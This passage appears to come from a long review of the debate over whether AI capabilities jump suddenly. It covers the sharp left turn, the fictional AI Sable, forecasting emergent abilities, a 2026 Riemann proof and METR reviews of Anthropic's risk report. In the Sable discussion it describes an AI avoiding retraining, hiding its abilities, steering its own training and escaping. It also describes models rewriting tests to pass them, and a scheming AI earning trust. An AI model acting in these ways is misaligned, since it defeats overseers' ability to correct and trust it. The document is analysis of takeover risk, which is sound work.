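Researchers could compare each saved version of o3 with a slightly weaker one from the same training run. Whether such comparisons will still help once AIs are able to take over depends partly on how suddenly AIs gain that ability. If capabilities follow the earlier trend, researchers can study a similar but weaker system for each dangerous one. After a discontinuity, meaning a jump in capabilities well above the trend, even the most similar weaker system might be too different for researchers to learn much from it.

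Collier thinks the book's argument depends on such a jump. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test", and she takes this to assume that a superintelligence will be very unlike any AI people can study beforehand. She expects more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She notes that AI has so far improved fairly predictably. Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but they have spent a good deal of time there. When he saw an earlier version of her review, he told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. She disagrees, at least about his arguments for certain doom.

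### One attempt or several

Harms replies that continuous progress can still be very fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, extends existing trends and ends with AIs that improve themselves explosively and kill everyone. He also thinks that having only one chance has nothing to do with speed. If astronomers discover an asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it, everything people already know about spacecraft is still useful, but that attempt has to work.

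He then makes the best case he can for Collier's view. A player who fights weak enemies early in a video game gains the skills to beat the strongest one at the end, and people might learn to align AIs in the same way. Harms thinks there is some truth in this and would like the stage with weak AIs to last as long as possible. But he doesn't count it as several attempts at the real problem, because beating an AI that tried to take over and couldn't is different from dealing with one that could.

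Collier answers that this makes the conclusion true by definition, and she doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Whether a takeover succeeds also depends on the people and other AIs that oppose it, so there is no particular IQ at which it becomes possible. The biologists she has asked are very sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in such stories without many slow experiments. She therefore expects AIs to pass through a wide range of ability in which they outdo human experts but would still fail to take over, and what people do while AIs are in that range could decide the outcome.

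Harms and Collier are partly counting different things. Harms counts only attempts to align an AI that would win, and only one of those can fail. Collier counts attempts to align AIs that are already superhuman in many ways, and people could survive several of those failures. The 2022 claim depends on how much the earlier attempts would reveal about the last one. Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between the two kinds of AI. In the supplement, they compare relying on earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. That is a real difficulty, but it can be overcome, as NASA showed when its first attempt to land on Mars succeeded with Viking 1 in 1976.

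Harms says that Yudkowsky considers present alignment work insufficient rather than irrelevant. Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, made the same reply to MacAskill, who had criticised the book for assuming a sudden jump. MacAskill asked in return how anyone could be so confident that the work will be insufficient, even counting future work done with the help of roughly human-level AIs and the extra time people might gain by restricting misaligned AIs or making deals with them. Concluding that only a global halt would make a real difference requires knowing that all of this adds almost nothing.

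A commenter asked in turn how anyone could be confident that the work would be enough. MacAskill hadn't said it would be. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high enough to call for many kinds of precaution at once, possibly including measures to slow AI down. He also doesn't assume that progress will be slow. His best guess is that once AIs fully automate AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years do at current rates, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger jump.

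If present work is "insufficient" rather than "irrelevant", the book no longer needs a discontinuity, but it has to show something different. If no present work carried over to a superintelligence, we could be sure of failure without knowing how hard alignment is. If some of it carries over, the book needs an estimate of how much work remains and how fast people can do it, and nobody has a good one. Bensinger argued that nobody should be more than 90 percent confident that a race to superintelligence will go well, so the chance of ruin is at least in double digits. MacAskill replied that this isn't what the book argues. Collier would agree that there is "an unacceptably high chance we might all die". Bensinger's version could justify drastic policies, but it doesn't support the title's claim that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence.

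### What is new on the night

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the Sable story a slow version of events. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains this and gives two examples of how abruptly technology can advance. The world learned of the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022, a year after experts had said that AI wouldn't master human language any time soon.

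The first example shows that an event can surprise others without being a sudden jump for the people responsible. The bomb's builders had worked on it for years and had tested an atomic bomb in New Mexico three weeks earlier. The events of Sable's night, by contrast, surprise Galvanic too.

Collier and the reader who challenged her account of Sable discussed the chapter in some detail, and from their exchange we can separate what Sable inherits from what it is the first to do.

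| Part of the story | Before Sable | On the first night |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to avoid the makers' control | AIs had thought about avoiding retraining since 2024 | The same kind of thought, with a plan that works |
| Getting round obstacles | Real models had already rewritten tests in order to pass them | Much more computing power to spend on the same habit |
| Reasoning in vectors | Engineers at Galvanic built it in | Sable develops concepts its makers can't read |
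| Influencing its own training | No earlier AI in the book succeeds at this | Sable chooses answers that will strengthen its plan |
| Parallel scaling | New with Sable | First used on this scale |

The reader thought this was an ordinary step between generations of AI. Large training runs often combine several new techniques, and the reader listed three for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5: outside tools, training on problems with checkable answers, and large amounts of text written by other AIs. By that standard, Sable's three new features are a little unusual, perhaps at the 80th percentile. The reader did accept that Sable's ability to steer its own training successfully was new.

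Collier replied that if Sable only does more of what earlier models did, lessons from those models should help to contain it. If those lessons are useless, she argued, Sable must be different in some important way, and the book should explain why to expect such an AI. She also thought the emphasis on deep capabilities defeating shallow tricks implied a threshold beyond which no safeguard works.

A third possibility is that the lessons would help but Galvanic doesn't use them. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to saying so in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, where they call the company's carelessness one of the weakest points in the story. They write that Galvanic "could have simply not wired together so many GPUs". They made the company careless partly because a more careful one would have lost control later, to a smarter AI, which would have been harder to write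 about.

This means that part of the jump is Galvanic's own doing. Suppose it had run Sable on 1,000 GPUs on the first night and doubled the number every night, so that it passed 200,000 on the ninth. Suppose also that Sable remembers its earlier nights, and that its new concepts arrive after 72 billion vectors, the number it produces in the first hour of the book's version. It would reach them on the fourth night, while running on 8,000 GPUs, with five hours left until morning:

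800,000 vectors a second × 18,000 seconds = 14.4 billion vectors

In the book, Sable has fifteen hours and 1,080 billion vectors left, which is 75 times as much thinking as on the slower schedule. The slower schedule wouldn't set off the silent alarm. But the engineers would find a much less prepared Sable in the morning, and they would have a chance to notice that its reasoning had become harder to translate before they doubled its hardware again.

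A LessWrong post, *it matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, generalizes this point. If alignment first fails in weak models, people effectively get several attempts, because the first badly misaligned AIs aren't very dangerous. If it first fails in models well above human level, people will already have had superhuman help with alignment research. According to the post, a failure near human level is the most dangerous, since people would have neither the experience nor the help. Sable is roughly at that level, since it is good enough to escape and plan but for three years isn't good enough to redesign itself. The post suggests deliberately provoking failures in weak models so that the first sharp left turn happens earlier.

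### Whether people could see it coming

In 2022 Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued that developers might be able to see a sharp left turn coming. They started from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. On seven of its tasks, small models scored poorly and the scores then shot up at a certain size, which looked like good evidence for sudden jumps. But the BIG-Bench paper also reported how much probability the models gave to each character of the right answer, and it rose smoothly as the models got larger, even among those that still failed the task.

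Suppose a model must get all 20 characters of an answer right and has the same chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is the chance for one character raised to the 20th power. The middle column of the table gives the natural logarithm of the chance for one character, the smoother measure that Perez and Nanda recommended.

| Chance for each character | Logarithm of that chance | Chance for the whole answer |
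|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.51 | 0.004% |
| 70% | −0.36 | 0.08% |
| 80% | −0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | −0.11 | 12% |
| 99% | −0.01 | 82% |

The logarithm rises by a similar amount from row to row, while the score on whole answers stays near zero and then jumps. Perez and Nanda hoped to use such measures on traits like power-seeking. If larger models assign steadily higher probability to some frightening behaviour, that is a warning, even if no model has shown it yet. They later clarified that the measures could indicate whether a turn towards deception was likely, but not exactly when it would happen.

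One reader of the proposal pointed out that Perez and Nanda had plotted only the tasks where scores jumped. Tasks where scores stayed flat might have equally smooth underlying curves, in which case a smooth curve would not help predict a jump. Another reader described a multiple-choice test on which the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together until the models reached a certain size, then diverged. A third asked what to measure to predict whether an AI will hide its abilities or hack the software of its own chips, since neither behavior has an answer key. Nanda said he still expected sudden changes inside networks to be a big deal.

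Later work has made the idea more practical. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a way to predict when future models will acquire an ability that today's models lack. Researchers train weaker models a little on the task, which makes the ability appear earlier, and then vary the amount of training to estimate when it would appear without that training. This works for abilities like school mathematics, where researchers have examples of success to train on. They would be more reluctant to train a model to escape in order to find out when models would do so without that training, though a company might try it with a very small model.

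The same arithmetic helps with the dispute between Collier and Harms, because a takeover might also need 20 steps to go right. An AI whose reliability at each step rose from 90 to 99 percent would go from usually failing to usually succeeding, without a jump in any of its skills. So a continuous trend can lead to a sudden danger, as Harms says. Collier could reply that an AI that was 80 percent reliable at each step would fail 99 times out of 100, and that people would learn a lot from those failures. But they would learn from them only if the AI tried, and an AI that knew its chances were poor might wait. Developers would then have to test the steps separately instead of learning from failed takeovers.

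Such tests have become harder to design. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran its 38 hardest software tasks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, but the tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's ability. METR relied partly on information from Anthropic to conclude that there had been no larger jump.

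### The Riemann hypothesis

Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis on its first night, but it keeps the proof to itself to avoid attention. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that they wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that it runs to 17 million lines. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had found it valid. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), Anthropic had not released the model used.

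Sable was right at least about the attention. Within three days, headlines included Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

The work took much longer than Sable's night and involved a person throughout. In Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had the idea of combining two approaches in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding real one, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline covers 41 days, about 60 times as long as Sable's run, from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to a proof of a more general version on 16 November.

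Whether this was a sudden jump depends on what one compares it with. Williams describes the steps that led up to it. In May an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the seven Millennium problems, and in October it released hundreds of significant results at once. Yet a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050. So well-informed people were still wrong by years after a fairly regular series of advances, most of them public. That should worry anyone who expects gradual progress to provide a warning, because the warning works only if people believe the trend.

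Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had most often named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be tested reliably, including making AIs better at building AIs. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which isn't yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that might soon produce uranium that is.

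Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that superhuman AI research may be close but is more optimistic about alignment. He writes that the sharp left turn "didn't happen". Claude went from a pleasant but dim chatbot to a superhuman mathematician, and he thinks people can trust it to work on their computers for weeks unsupervised. He doubts that Alpöge would have noticed if Claude had said the problem was beyond it or had talked Alpöge into an easier one, just as Galvanic doesn't notice when Sable does much the same.

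Claude had the mathematical ability that Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable and an opportunity to hide it, but unlike Sable, it handed over the proof. Soares wrote in 2022 that he might change his mind if AIs passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. The proof may even partly meet Byrnes's stricter condition, since Claude seems to have produced new ideas, selected the good ones and built on them in one field. But it had Alpöge's guidance and a checker that could reject every mistake.

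There are good reasons not to give it too much weight. Soares expected the turn to come when AIs master subjects that give them power over the world, and number theory isn't an obvious example. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so the same model might struggle to plan a wedding. If so, Claude hasn't passed the threshold Soares had in mind. And Yudkowsky meant his canary to warn of dangerous ability, which could appear before AIs turn on people, so the lack of harm so far doesn't show that people are safe.

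A single honest result is also weak evidence about an AI that would choose carefully when to be dishonest. Alpöge asked for a proof, and Claude lost nothing, as far as anyone knows, by giving him one, whereas Sable has a plan to protect. A scheming AI might also have given him the proof, to earn the trust that Snider now thinks Claude deserves.

On balance, the proof counts more against the story than against the 2022 claim. Yudkowsky and Soares used the Riemann hypothesis to show how capable Sable had become by the time its restraints failed, and a real AI has now proved it with no known failure of that kind. They can fairly answer that it was one of the details they never meant as a prediction. But each time AIs pass a threshold without a sharp left turn, Soares has fewer left that he could name as the point where the turn happens.

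Snider's more practical argument is about the order in which abilities arrive. AIs became superhuman at research before they could act widely in the world on their own, which he considers lucky because such AIs might be able to automate alignment research first. This resembles the hopeful case in which alignment holds until AIs are good enough to help. Another commenter asked how research differs from acting in the world, since neither has to involve a robot. The question is reasonable, because Snider would leave such a model alone with a computer for weeks. Another doubted that research would find anything, suspecting that the only alignment to discover is a weak kind that fails the first time a superintelligence strongly wants it to. If so, an excellent automated researcher would mainly bring superintelligence closer.

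### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's case for the safety of its models relies partly on continuity. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. The report lists among the limitations the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Collier and Harms disagree about nearly the same point, and Anthropic doesn't treat it as settled.

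METR examined that part of the case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

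If METR is right, the safe record of these models is weaker evidence about alignment than Snider supposes, because models that could do little damage would have a good record whether or not they were aligned. The main protection would also shrink as models improve, whether in a jump or along a trend. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated R&D too, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Alpöge announced his proof fifteen days later.
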